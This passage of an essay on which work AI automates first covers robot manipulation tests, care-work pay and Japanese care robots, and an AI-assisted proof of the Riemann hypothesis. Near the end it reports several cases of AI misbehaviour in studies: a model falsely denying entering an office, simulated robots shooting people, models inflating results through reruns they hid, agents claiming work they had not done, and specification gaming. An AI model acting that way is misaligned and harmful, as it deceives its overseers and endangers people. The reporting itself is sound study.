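The two touch tests come from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. They gave Astra images from simulated fingertip sensors, along with a few demonstrations. On UniVTAC, touch raised its success rate at pulling out a key from 30% to 90%. Even without touch, Astra's average on both tests was higher than the best specialised model's. It still could not reliably tell objects apart by weight. Astra had only ten trials on most tasks, whereas the specialised models' scores came from the full tests, so the averages are more informative than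 the result on any single task.

The Apple result is the most relevant to a home because the arm was real. Claude succeeded in 104 of 108 trials. It moved objects aside to find hidden ones, and when an upturned bowl was too wide to grip, it pushed a plate into position and knocked the bowl onto it. Some of its lead over the specialised models came from software they didn't have, which let it restart the arm after a collision. Without that software it succeeded in 94 trials, still nearly twice as many as the better specialised model. But none of the tasks involved cloth, and Claude's successful trials took an average of 280 seconds, against 44 and 62 for the specialised models. For about three-quarters of Claude's time, the arm was idle while Claude reasoned. Claude also couldn't change a movement once it had started, so it couldn't catch a shirt as it slipped.

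General-purpose models seem to have got around part of the data shortage. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested whether Astra's skill came from patterns learned from robot movements. Its performance dropped a lot when it had to generate such movements directly, which suggests that most of the skill came from elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that Astra uses its general visual and spatial understanding to choose where a gripper should go, while conventional software handles the motion. This works less well when the motion itself is difficult. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra was still unreliable at manipulating an object within a robot hand.

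Practice can close some of the remaining gap. Bagherieh and colleagues gave Claude up to 48 practice attempts at each RoboDojo task and let it keep notes and code from them. Its success rate rose from 26.4% to 84.1%, although they ran the practice five times per task and used the best result. The top score in the public ranking had also risen, from 19.3% in September to 68.9% in early November, so robot figures that are even a few months old can be badly out of date.

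In Project Fetch, Claude programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the best human team, but this is weaker evidence about housework. Ilie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The faster team, which had help from an older Claude model, took 181 minutes, and none of the people were roboticists. The tasks, such as writing a program to detect a beach ball, were mostly software work, which Claude was already good at. With a hand controller and some practice, people could use the robot to nudge the ball back, but neither they nor Claude could write a program that did it. A researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

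The experiment suggests that robots will need much less expert labour to set up, which could make them cheaper to install. It didn't test leg control. Anthropic reported separately in 2026 that general-purpose models could not control humanoid robots without a network already trained to handle the body's movements.

### Brooks's objection and the case for scaling

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous however much investors spend on training them, because companies were training them mainly on video. People rely constantly on touch, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Speech and image recognition had large stores of suitable recordings to learn from, but nobody has collected touch data on that scale. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they will look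 like neither people nor today's machines.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's rule that a robot technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine. If "works" means cleaning a kitchen in 200 steps, a robot that works 99.9% of the time can have only one unrepaired failure in about 200,000 steps.

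People who expect scaling to work cite what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the bitter lesson, that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human expertise. Leet and colleagues present their results as a sign that this is now happening in robotics. Among the models they tested, the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The fastest rate rose from 12 to 54 subtasks an hour, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 per subtask, though no single model achieved both. Anthropic's Project Fetch team likewise attributed Claude's improvement to general scaling, with no concerted effort on robotics.

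The doubling time is less impressive than it sounds because the best score was 48%, with credit for partly finished tasks, so it can double only once more. For a long chore, it matters more to raise the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, which would barely change an average score. A better measure would be how quickly unrepaired failures become rarer. On Apple's tasks, the failure rate was 72% with π0.5 and 4% with a general-purpose model released the following year, which is much faster than gaining one nine of reliability per decade. But early failures are usually the easiest to remove, and these were short tasks on a table.

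Yang and colleagues' results count partly against Brooks. If Astra can interpret touch as a kind of picture after a few examples, engineers may not need a vast archive of touch recordings. The results also give some support to his claim that touch matters, since adding it raised Astra's success rate on six of the 19 tasks, though it lowered the rate on four. But the fingertips were simulated and never wear out, so his argument about hands remains largely untested. To answer him convincingly, a robot would have to fold mixed laundry in unfamiliar homes for months, with its owner publishing every failure and remote correction.

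In the comparison with pay, the 2026 results matter most for the first sense of machine difficulty, which is whether any machine can do the task. Much of the sorting, carrying and tidying in a home now looks possible for a general-purpose model with suitable arms. Cost and reliability are further behind. The errors also fit the narrower version of Moravec's claim. Models that rarely choose the wrong object still close the gripper a centimetre away from it, a mistake that hardly any cleaners make, whatever their wage.

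## Caring for older people: why the work is low-paid and what robots have managed

Lifting a frail person is riskier for a robot to attempt than picking up a shirt, because it can't undo the harm if it drops them. Yet lifting and washing people pays about the same as cleaning. In the United States, home health and personal care aides do much of the paid work, helping people wash, dress, eat and move around at home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* lists 4,347,700 of these jobs in 2024, with median pay of $16.78 an hour. WageDex, a website that republishes the Bureau's pay data, gives a median of $35,800 a year for May 2025, or about $17.20 an hour. Nearly all of the 825 occupations it lists pay more.

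The yearly figure assumes full-time, year-round work, which many carers don't have. PHI (2025), a US organisation that studies the care workforce, puts direct care workers' median annual earnings at just under $26,000. More than a third of these workers, who include nursing assistants as well as aides, live in low-income households. Employers of aides usually ask for a high-school diploma and provide short training on the job. The Bureau expects the number of aide jobs to grow by 739,800, or 17%, between 2024 and 2034.

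### Why common skills might be both cheap and hard to automate

In one morning, an aide might get a man out of bed without hurting him, notice that he is eating less than last week, calm him when he is confused and button his shirt. Moravec's account implies that evolution made such skills common in people and hard to rebuild in machines. If so, the same cause keeps the pay low and makes the work hard to automate.

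Ordinary supply and demand explains why care work is low-paid. Suppose a town has the same demand for carers as for accountants. At an hourly wage of *w* dollars, customers want to hire 100 − 2*w* of either. Nobody will do care work for $10, but each dollar above that brings in 14 more people, because so many are able to do it. The town has only 30 qualified accountants, who will all work at any wage between $15 and $35. Supply therefore meets demand at $15 for carers, with 70 hired, and at $35 for accountants, with all 30 hired.

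The wage for carers settles at $15, where 14 × (*w* − 10) equals 100 − 2*w*. The wage for accountants has to rise to $35, where customers want only 30 of them. Suppose the town's population ages and its businesses grow, so that customers want 24 more carers and 24 more accountants at every wage.

| | Carers | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at first | $15 | $35 |
| People employed at first | 70 | 30 |
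| Hourly wage after demand grows | $16.50 | $47 |
| People employed after demand grows | 91 | 30 |

The same growth in demand raises carers' pay by 10% and accountants' pay by 34%, so an occupation can be among the fastest-growing in a country and still stay near the bottom of its pay scale.

Carers are scarcer in reality than in the example. Many people who could do the work don't want to, since it involves heavy lifting and handling other people's bodies, often at night. According to WageDex, the median wage for US aides rose by 41.6% between May 2019 and May 2025, before inflation, while the typical occupation gained 24.5%. But aides started from a median of $25,280 a year, so they were still poorly paid after the rise.

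### Surgeons, and jobs that need only reading

Surgery is physically difficult for machines, yet it pays extremely well. Bull Brief's *Care Economy Expansion* (2026), a blog post that quotes Bureau of Labor Statistics data second-hand, reports that surgeons can earn more than $450,000 a year, about 13 times an aide's pay. The same evolution produced a surgeon's hands and an aide's, but few people have the decade or more of training and the licence required to operate.

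Typing the contents of forms into a computer is also low-paid, because nearly every adult in a rich country can do it. But machines can copy text much more easily than they can care for people. Writing is only a few thousand years old, which is too recent for evolution to have refined our ability to read.

Pay depends on how rare a skill is, while difficulty for machines depends, if Moravec was right, on how old the skill is in evolutionary terms. Low pay and difficulty for machines often go together because old skills are usually common. The pattern fails when schools make a recent skill common, or when long training builds a rare skill on an old one. So the argument about evolution can explain why an aide's work is low-paid and hard to automate, but it gives no reason to expect low pay in every job that is hard to automate.

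### The care pay penalty and public budgets

Research on what economists and sociologists call the care penalty suggests that carers earn less than they could in other jobs that are equally easy to enter, and so that common skills are not the whole explanation for their low pay. *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2001) used a survey that follows the same Americans over many years, and defined care broadly to include teaching, counselling, health services and looking after children.

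By following the same people over time, researchers can compare each person's pay in a care job with their pay in another job. If a woman earns $20 an hour in an office and $18 in a nursery, her general ability can't explain the difference, because she brought it to both jobs. But the method only removes the effect of characteristics that stay the same. If she moved to the nursery because illness had left her unable to take demanding work, researchers would mistake the effect of her illness for a pay penalty for caring.

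In *Informal and Formal, Unpaid and Underpaid*, Folbre (2015) summarises a finding that most care occupations paid less than others, even after researchers allowed for many other differences. Two British studies had similar results, though the researchers were sceptical about some of the claims. *Wages of Power vs. Wages of Care* also describes lower pay in care jobs after allowing for workers' skills and other features of the work. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Care work as a team sport* reports that an updated American analysis confirmed this pay penalty, while workers in finance earn more than their personal characteristics would predict.

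In that article Folbre compares care to playing defense in American football, where it is hard to say how much one player contributed to a win. An aide cannot point to a prevented fall the way a trader can point to a profit. Some carers may also accept lower pay because they value the work, which would make the pay penalty partly a result of their preferences.

The wage penalty for care work is unlikely to account for most of aides' low pay. In May 2024 aides earned about $7 an hour less than the median for all occupations. If the penalty were 10%, removing it would raise their pay to about $18.60 and close roughly a quarter of that gap. Laundry workers and cleaners, who don't do care work, earned $16 to $17, so a large supply of potential workers seems enough to keep wages that low. The penalty better explains why aides don't earn noticeably more than cleaners despite having more responsibility.

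Neither explanation accounts for Japan, where care workers are poorly paid despite a severe shortage. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues report in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2026) that Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage. Yet care had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy generally. The government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

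In Japan the government sets the prices for publicly covered care, and every home charges the same. Homes therefore can't raise their prices to fund higher wages and attract staff, as they would in an open market. In the invented town, if public funding covers a wage of no more than $13, agencies want 74 carers but only 42 people take the job, so 32 posts stay empty. American aides face a milder constraint, since much of their pay comes from public programmes and depends on what states can afford. Where public budgets hold wages down, low pay doesn't mean that workers are plentiful, and it understates what people would pay for another hour of care.

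### Japan's care robots

Few countries besides Japan have introduced robots widely in elder care. Japan's government had spent more than $300 million on research and development for care robots by 2018, according to Ross Clennett (2024). The country's economy ministry counts a machine as a robot only if it senses, makes a decision and acts physically in response. The official categories of care robot include wearable lifting aids, toileting aids, monitoring systems and robots for dementia therapy.

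In 2015, some Japanese prefectures (regional governments) began to subsidise robot purchases, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. For a 200,000-yen robot, the home's share equalled about 104 hours of a care worker's pay. If the robot lasted five years and needed no repairs, the home would recover its share by saving 24 minutes of work a week.

James Wright, who studied elder care in Japan, found that even small savings were hard to achieve. In *Relatives and Robots*, from the Association for Anthropology, Gerontology and the Life Course, he describes spending seven months at a care home. He first observed how staff worked without robots, then watched what happened when the home introduced three.

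Hug was a lifting robot, something like a small forklift, that helped residents out of a bed or chair. Staff needed the help, because some residents required eight lifts a day and 86% of the staff complained of back pain. But workers had to wheel the machine from room to room and get each resident into position, and they soon went back to lifting by hand. If a machine adds three minutes to each lift, a resident who needs eight lifts a day takes an extra 24 minutes of staff time daily, and ten such residents take an extra four hours.

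Paro is a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound. One resident became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it, and staff had to supervise her time with it. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and repeat its movements and instructions for the residents. All three robots also needed somebody to set them up, clean them and put them away. The home's director decided that none had saved enough work, and the home stopped using them.

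Staff found that Paro made more work for them, though some residents plainly enjoyed it. A home might reasonably pay for a robot that gives residents pleasure, but this would be an extra service, and the home would still need the same number of carers.

Wright studied only one home, whereas Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed many Japanese homes over time in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. They found that homes adopting robots employed more people and kept them longer. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. As robots took over specific tasks, care workers spent more of their effort on what the researchers call "human touch" work. Homes with robots also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers, the sores that come from lying in one position. However, in a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers reported more falls in homes with mobility robots,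 which help residents with daily physical activities.

Earlier work by the same team found a similar pattern in staffing. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan’s Aging Society* reports that homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than homes without them. That is between one and four extra people in a home that would otherwise employ 50.

This doesn't prove that robots create jobs, because well-run or growing homes may be more likely to buy robots. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise, which affected how many robots homes bought but probably had little to do with how well any particular home was doing. If homes in prefectures with generous subsidies also hired more people, robots are a more plausible cause. Using data from 2017, the researchers found that robots made it easier to keep staff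 and increased the number of carers and nurses on flexible contracts. The study appeared in a journal in August 2026, and Stanford University (2026) says robots can help with labour shortages without necessarily displacing workers.

The staffing figures also can't show whether robots could have replaced anyone, because of legal minimums and unfilled posts. Japanese law sets a minimum ratio of staff to residents, and a home at that minimum can't cut its staff, however much work its robots do. A home with unfilled posts will use any hours that robots save for work it was already short of people to do. Both the figures and Wright's work do indicate that care robots of that generation didn't reduce the number of people a home needed. Eggleston and colleagues add that few studies anywhere have found that technology consistently reduces the workload of support staff.

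### Talk, monitoring and touch

Machines have improved most at talking. The robot Pepper could follow a programme of exercises but couldn't hold much of a conversation, whereas a language model can now chat for hours about a resident's childhood at very little cost. Conversation is as common a skill as buttoning a shirt, so this counts against the simplest version of the argument that common skills are hard for machines.

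A machine that converses fluently may not relieve loneliness as well as a visitor does. Carers also do much of their talking while their hands are busy. Someone helping a frightened woman to stand has to reassure her while feeling whether her knees are giving way.

A monitoring system is useful even if it can detect only one thing, such as a resident leaving the bed. One system can cover several beds, which lowers the cost per resident, and staff can look in on people who need them instead of checking every room. False alarms reduce the saving. In a home with 50 residents, one false alarm per resident per night means 50 wasted trips. Even when an alarm is correct, a person still has to provide the help. An experienced carer also notices things that nobody set a sensor to detect, such as a new limp or an untouched breakfast.

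Robots are furthest behind in care that involves touch. In early 2025 researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo demonstrated AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid that rolled a man from his back onto his side, as carers do when they change someone or prevent pressure ulcers. Its developers expected it to be ready for care homes around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen, or about five years of full-time pay for one care worker at the 2017 rate. Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

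General-purpose AI models have since made humanoids easier to direct, though the tests so far involve no care. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. The model practised each of ten tasks five times, keeping its own notes and code, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. Every model walked the robot to its destination every time without disturbing a package on the way. GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest scorer, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, including all ten at fitting a part onto a cart arriving by conveyor. But the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dish into a dishwasher, and none finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

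A person is harder to handle than a wet towel. People shift their weight, grab at things, and feel pain in places that a camera can't show. They also need lifting so often that a failure rate that would be excellent in a laundry would be alarming in a care home. A resident who needs eight lifts a day needs 2,920 a year, and 50 such residents need 146,000. A robot that succeeded 99.9% of the time would fail 146 times a year in that home. Not every failure would be a fall, but to fail only once a year, the robot would have to succeed about 99.9993% of the time. Under Brooks's rule of ten years for each additional nine, getting there from 99.9% would take more than 20 years. Robots have recently improved much faster than that on short tabletop tasks, where mistakes do little harm and researchers can run thousands of trials. Robots can't practise lifting residents that way, because a failed lift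 could injure someone.

For now, the more practical machines leave a person in charge and bear some of the weight when lifting. They could reduce the strain on carers' backs and help care homes keep staff, which would be valuable in a country with so many vacancies. But they would have little effect on the number of paid hours of care needed.

### Good answers in writing, mistakes at the controls

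A care robot also has to understand what is going on around it. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' December 2026 tests, Claude models did this much better in writing than when controlling a simulated robot.

The most likely explanation for a mistake such as bringing a knife to a toddler is that a model controlling a robot has to work out from camera images who is in the room and what they are holding. A written description of the scene already identifies the child, so the model only has to know that toddlers shouldn't have knives. In a care home, the equivalent would be recognising that the man asking for his car keys is a resident with dementia. Carers notice such things all day, and this is so ordinary that hardly anyone thinks of it as a skill.

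In 62 of 100 runs, the model Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. This result is harder to attribute to poor vision. Families and managers would often depend on a robot's own account of what happened overnight, so a robot that moved safely but gave false reports would still be unfit for the job. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, but the results still show that text-only tests can't establish that a model is safe in a robot.

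Models from different companies also behave very differently. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, told models to deliver a package with a simulated robot that carried a gun. When a protester blocked a warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

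Care-home robots would be unarmed, but confused residents do stand in doorways, and a heavy machine can injure them. The better models' results are encouraging, though 30 runs of a scene is a short test. A model that did something dangerous in one run out of 20 would have about a one-in-five chance of completing all 30 without a mistake.

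## Mathematics and software

Software developers earn nearly four times as much as the aides who lift and wash people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts developers' median pay at $135,980 a year in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Mathematicians earned a median of $126,710, according to WageDex. By the end of 2026, AI could do far more of the work in both fields than robots could do of housework or care work.

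The United States has about 1.7 million software developers but only about 2,000 people whose job title is mathematician. At median pay, the developers' wage bill is roughly $234 billion a year and the mathematicians' is about $260 million, a ratio of around 900 to 1. A wage-weighted score measures the share of the total wage bill that goes to work a machine can do, so it would hardly change if a machine took over all of the mathematicians' work. Most people who prove theorems for a living are professors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them as postsecondary teachers, whose median pay across all subjects is $85,330.

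### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it had become the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), and adding up these densities gives an estimate of the number of primes below any given point. Below a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. Riemann connected such errors to the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as its input. He hypothesized that, apart from one well-understood family, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line. If so, the error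 for primes up to *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π once *x* is above about 2,700. For a million, that bound is about 550.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the direction, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reports that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Instead of publishing it, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

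Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, so nobody has to read the steps. People still have to check that the code proves the right statement and adds no assumptions of its own, and that the kernel has no bugs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written kernel checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

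In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had just built a checker with a mathematical proof of its correctness, and it accepted Alpöge's code.

The Riemann hypothesis is true, but people don't yet understand why. 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the leading mathematicians Terence Tao and James Maynard, who both expect it to take time to absorb the ideas in the proof. Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and the quarter of a million unpublished pages have so far given them few such methods.

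The result also bears on Narayanan's complaint that AI researchers choose the examples that make Moravec's paradox look true. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as arguing that after earlier successes it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it for decades as a warning sign of very capable AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

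### Rewriting large programs

Programmers sometimes move a program into a different language to make it faster or safer. They used to avoid this where they could, because it took years and gave users few new features. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. One engineer supervising Claude finished the work in 11 days.

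GitHub's project was larger and slower. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the company rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. A team of five developers on median pay would have earned about $1 million over 18 months. The AI bill plus one median salary for three and a half months comes to about $160,000, before counting the colleagues who helped. Even if their time doubled that figure, the AI would be cost-competitive by a wide margin. The same is true of robots in only 0.3% of job tasks.

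AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing software, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same inputs and look for differences. A new product has no existing program to compare it with, and somebody has to decide its purpose.

AI also writes most of the everyday code at the leading laboratories. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at these laboratories now code entirely through AI, and increasingly use it to write tests and check code too. Both accounts come from a company that sells coding tools, and the amount of code written isn't a measure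 of how much useful software was produced.

AI has taken over writing code faster than the rest of a software developer's job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics begins its description of the job with asking customers how they plan to use the software, and notes that some developers leave the coding to others. It still projects 10% more jobs for software developers between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations.

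### Inventing a training method and answering open questions

AI research also pays well and consists largely of mathematics and code, yet models did much worse at it when they had to come up with the ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a better way of training a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after Epoch adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable's method didn't improve performance at all.

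Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of several runs will look like progress even if the method does nothing. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Newer models whose training data probably included SDPO still failed to match it fully, which suggests that models struggled to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them.

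In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a looser task. For each of two unpublished research papers, they gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

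The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Their judgement was weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, inconclusive tests, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

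Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. Narayanan, one of the study's authors, had argued months earlier that AI could not yet replace human experts in research. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, and a larger study in other sciences found something similar. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. The agents failed an integrity check in 114 of them, most often because they claimed work they hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records.

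The laboratories describe their own experience more favourably. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. Most of the failures above come from models that have since been replaced. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in November 2026 that the abilities behind AI research were also getting harder to measure.

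### Three explanations for the early successes

Mathematics and programming are recent skills, which evolution has had no time to refine. Moravec used this to explain why such skills are easier for machines, and Erdil gives a modified version of his explanation. A second explanation is that people have written down an enormous amount of both, so models have plenty to learn from. A third is that a computer can check the answers.

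Checking helps because it lets a model produce its own training data. Suppose a model solves one problem in 100. If it makes 10,000 attempts, a checker can pick out the 100 correct solutions for it to learn from, without a person writing or marking any of them. After that training the model might solve two in 100, so the next round would give 200. Without the checker, the 100 correct solutions would be mixed in with 9,900 wrong ones. A checker also helps while the model works, because the model can use it to find a false step before building on it.

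In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Narayanan suggests that this mechanism may explain why AI is better at chess than at law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each of them. Nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately, so a model has much less to practise on. He also suggests a second limit, likewise unrelated to evolution, which is that a model can't reason its way past gaps in human knowledge, for example in medicine.

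We can't use the rewritten programs to choose between the explanations, because software is recent, well documented and easy to test. Other cases are more useful, and the table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only factor.

| Work | Recent origin | Plentiful data | Automatic checking | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a program | Early | Early | Early | Early |
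| Proofs in Lean | Early | Late | Early | Early |
| Realistic pictures | Early | Early | Late | Early |
| Open research questions | Early | Early | Late | Still mostly failing |
| Robot tasks in a simulator | Late | Late | Early | Fast gains from practice |

Lean is in the "late" column for data because people have written little of it. Sutherland counted 8,322 files in Mathlib and 175,187 modules in the proof's code, about 20 times as many. The entry is debatable because models have also been trained on a lot of ordinary mathematics, but no training text could have supplied this proof. The simulator row refers to the automatically scored practice that Bagherieh and colleagues gave Claude. Handling objects is an old skill with little recorded data, so the other two explanations would not lead us to expect that.

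No program can certify that an image looks real, but models learned to make convincing images from a vast number of examples. It seems that data is enough to bring a model up to the standard of what people have already made, while a checker lets it go further. A model can make a convincing photograph by imitating existing ones, but nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so there is no proof to imitate.

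Epoch's training-method test is also an imperfect fit, because it had an automatic score, but that score was noisy and took a lot of computing time to produce. If one training run takes 50 hours of chip time, 3,000 hours allow 60 attempts, and chance can hide a small improvement in any of them. Models have done better where scoring takes less computation. Fable set a record for training a small image-recognition network as fast as possible, a task in which researchers can run each solution 200 times, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. As the title indicates, Fable was also good at exploiting loopholes in the rules, which is the usual risk with an automatic score. Even with quick feedback, models showed limited originality in a similar contest run by the company Prime Intellect, where the best solutions used ingredients that resembled published ones and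 no run produced a fundamentally new method.

In the table, the automatic-checking explanation fails only for the pictures. The recent-origin explanation fails for open research and the robot tasks, and the plentiful-data explanation fails for those two and the Lean proofs, although the Lean entry is debatable. Five hand-picked cases can't rule out either of the weaker explanations. Evolution may still matter for manual work, where its effect is hard to separate from that of scarce data.

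An experiment already under way in economics could separate the effect of checking from that of the other two factors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well AI models find errors in research that evaluates public policies. Early reasoning models caught about 30% of the errors, and in July 2026 one model caught 99% in papers with a single error. False alarms matter as much as this figure, since a checker that flags everything would also catch every error. Still, cheap and accurate checking of such papers now looks possible. The age of the skill and the stock of published papers have stayed much the same, so if models trained against these checkers soon write policy papers that specialists accept, checking was the bottleneck.

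AI agents might instead write error-free papers that nobody wants to read. That outcome would suggest that they lack judgement about which questions and evidence are worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues' results make it a real possibility, because their AI reviewers had already spotted many of the faults that the human experts found, but the agents could not work out how to respond to them.

How well pay predicts automation depends on why machines find some skilled work easy. If recent skills are easy for machines because they are recent, and well paid because few people have them, high pay among desk jobs should be a fair predictor of early automation. If it matters more how easily a computer can check the work, pay is a poor predictor, because the market doesn't set wages on that basis. Computer and information systems managers, for example, earn a median of $175,140, more than the developers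 they direct, but no test suite can show whether they hired the right person or cancelled the right project.

### Erdil's predictions after two years

In December 2024, Erdil listed four kinds of work that he expected AI to take over, wholly or in part, before jobs such as plumbing and surgery.

| Erdil's prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis; agents do the engineering of AI research but fail at open questions | Right for mathematics, half right for research |
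| Software engineering | AI writes over 90% of the code at one leading laboratory; rewrites take weeks or months | Right |
| Novels, music and digital art | People can hardly tell recent AI images from real ones | Right for images |
| Remote parts of senior management, with people keeping the posts | Models help with planning but fall short of employees | Too early to score |

Erdil expected people and machines to produce the data that research lacked. This has worked much better in mathematics, where a checker can reject bad data, than in open-ended research, where no checker can yet do so reliably.

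In a survey on digital art in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults picked out images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The survey didn't measure the ability to follow a client's brief or revise a picture on request, which an illustrator also needs.

The management prediction was the most cautious of the four, since Erdil expected AI to make senior managers more productive, not to replace them. The closest evidence is a test on Epoch's own office work, which included planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Planning a project at a small research group is very different from running a large company, so this result is weak evidence about whether he was right.

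Two of the successful predictions were fairly easy to make. By the end of 2024, programmers were already using AI assistants every day and image generators were popular, so Erdil was partly extending visible trends. His prediction about mathematics was bolder, since a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected the proof to be nine years away. But getting the order right doesn't show that his reason for it was correct. Someone who ignored evolution and asked which answers a computer could check would also have put mathematics and software near the top, and would have been more doubtful about open-ended research.

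## Taxi driving and radiology: two jobs that do not fit the pattern

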